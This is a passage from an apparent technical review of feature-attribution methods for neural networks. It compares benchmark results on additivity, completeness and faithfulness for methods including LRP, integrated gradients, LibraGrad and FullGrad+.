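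Which attribution method ranks best in a pixel-deletion test can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs by how the prediction changed as pixels were deleted. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether the replacement was noise, a constant color, a local average or something else.

Another problem is that a network may perform badly on an image with a deleted patch simply because such images are unfamiliar, whatever the patch showed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, measured this by deleting the patches whose removal most reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 76% to 42%. After further training on images with randomly deleted patches, it fell only from 77% to 54%.

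Their benchmark uses networks trained in this way. It deletes one patch at a time and checks whether the patches rank the same by drop in class score as by summed attribution. Among 23 methods, signed scores often did better than their absolute values. Taking absolute values breaks additivity, but it also hides which patches count against the class, which is enough to explain the result. The benchmark can't test whether the total is correct, because adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution would change the total but not the ranking of equal-sized patches.

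Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, tested additivity more directly. Their starting point is the identity from Srinivas and Fleuret, in which the contributions of inputs and biases together sum to the output. Attention, layer normalization and some activation functions break it, and LibraGrad restores it by holding parts of these operations constant or halving gradients when it computes them. Mehri and colleagues then hid parts of images in order of their scores and measured how much an image transformer's accuracy suffered. The next table gives averages over four datasets, where higher is better:

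| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| AttCAT, which combines gradients and attention | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

Mehri and colleagues take such results as evidence that the identity matters for faithfulness, but the repaired gradients may help because they are better gradients. Gradient times input, the method whose sum the repair affects most directly, hardly improved, and it got worse on X-ray images. FullGrad+ had the highest average with LibraGrad, yet its scores don't sum to the output. It adds the contributions from the inputs, every hidden layer and all the biases, so its total on the example network would be 9 + 8 − 1 = 16.

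The other methods in the same comparison don't rank by additivity either. Integrated gradients, which is complete, scored 36.6, slightly below ordinary gradient times input. Ali and colleagues' version of LRP, designed to conserve relevance, scored 33.9, while AttnLRP, which loses relevance in softmax, scored 40.6. Raw attention weights, which don't decompose the output, scored 43.1. Assigning scores at random gave 26.9.

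Comparisons from 2026 are similarly mixed:

- In *Playing the network backward*, raising LRP's epsilon from 0.5 to 2 improved one pixel-removal score from 5.14 to 4.91 (lower is better) and left another unchanged, although a larger epsilon discards more relevance. DeepLIFT scored 5.29 on the first measure.
- *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP more faithful than gradient times input on every network it tested, with scores such as 1.20 against −0.60. But LRP also beat integrated gradients, so completeness wasn't enough.
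- *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a rival method based on sets of interacting features, found that neither LRP nor DeepLIFT was consistently faithful.

None of these benchmarks isolates the treatment of the bias, which would require running the same rule on the same network with and without the bias in the denominator. Hesse and colleagues' 2024 benchmark includes a ResNet-50 with biases and one without, but these are different networks, with accuracies of 75.1% and 73.3%. Mehri and colleagues' main comparison includes the method DecompX without biases but not with them. It is therefore still unknown whether dropping the bias makes LRP more or less faithful on real networks.

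### What a wrong sum reveals

A wrong sum is more informative than a correct one. If the scores should add up to a known total but miss it by more than rounding can explain, some contribution is missing or the program has counted one twice. Mehri and colleagues use the gap between the summed scores and the output to confirm their theory and check their code. The software errors described earlier, such as an activation function without a rule, would be hard to notice in a heatmap. Completeness also rules out the all-zero scores that gradients can give when a network saturates.

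Additive scores can also be summed in groups without changing what they measure. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain predictions of a patient's risk during surgery. Each signal supplies many features, and the researchers add those features' scores to get one score per signal. Averaging the scores would have changed the total and put the signals on a different scale from the patient's other features.
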